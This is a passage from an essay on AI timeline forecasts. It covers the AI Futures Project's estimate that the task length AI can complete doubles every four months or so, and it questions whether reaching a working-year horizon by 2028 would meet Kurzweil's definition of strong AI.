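The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, bases its forecasts on trends in what AI can do. Its first milestone is an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of task AI can complete is doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Seven doublings from METR's March 2026 estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview would bring that length to about 2,000 hours, or a working year. At this pace, AI would reach it in the second half of 2028.

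That calculation seems to support Kurzweil's date, but like his own curves, it assumes that the trend will continue. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, and a system that could do a year of programming might still be unable to run a school or repair a roof.

The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even so, a system could pass both sets of Metaculus's tests and still fall well short of the best professionals in many occupations. Kurzweil's definition of strong AI is closer to the institute's standard than to the easier set of tests. If a machine passes those tests in 2028 and people agree to call it AGI, he will probably claim success, but showing that it meets his own definition will require much more evidence.
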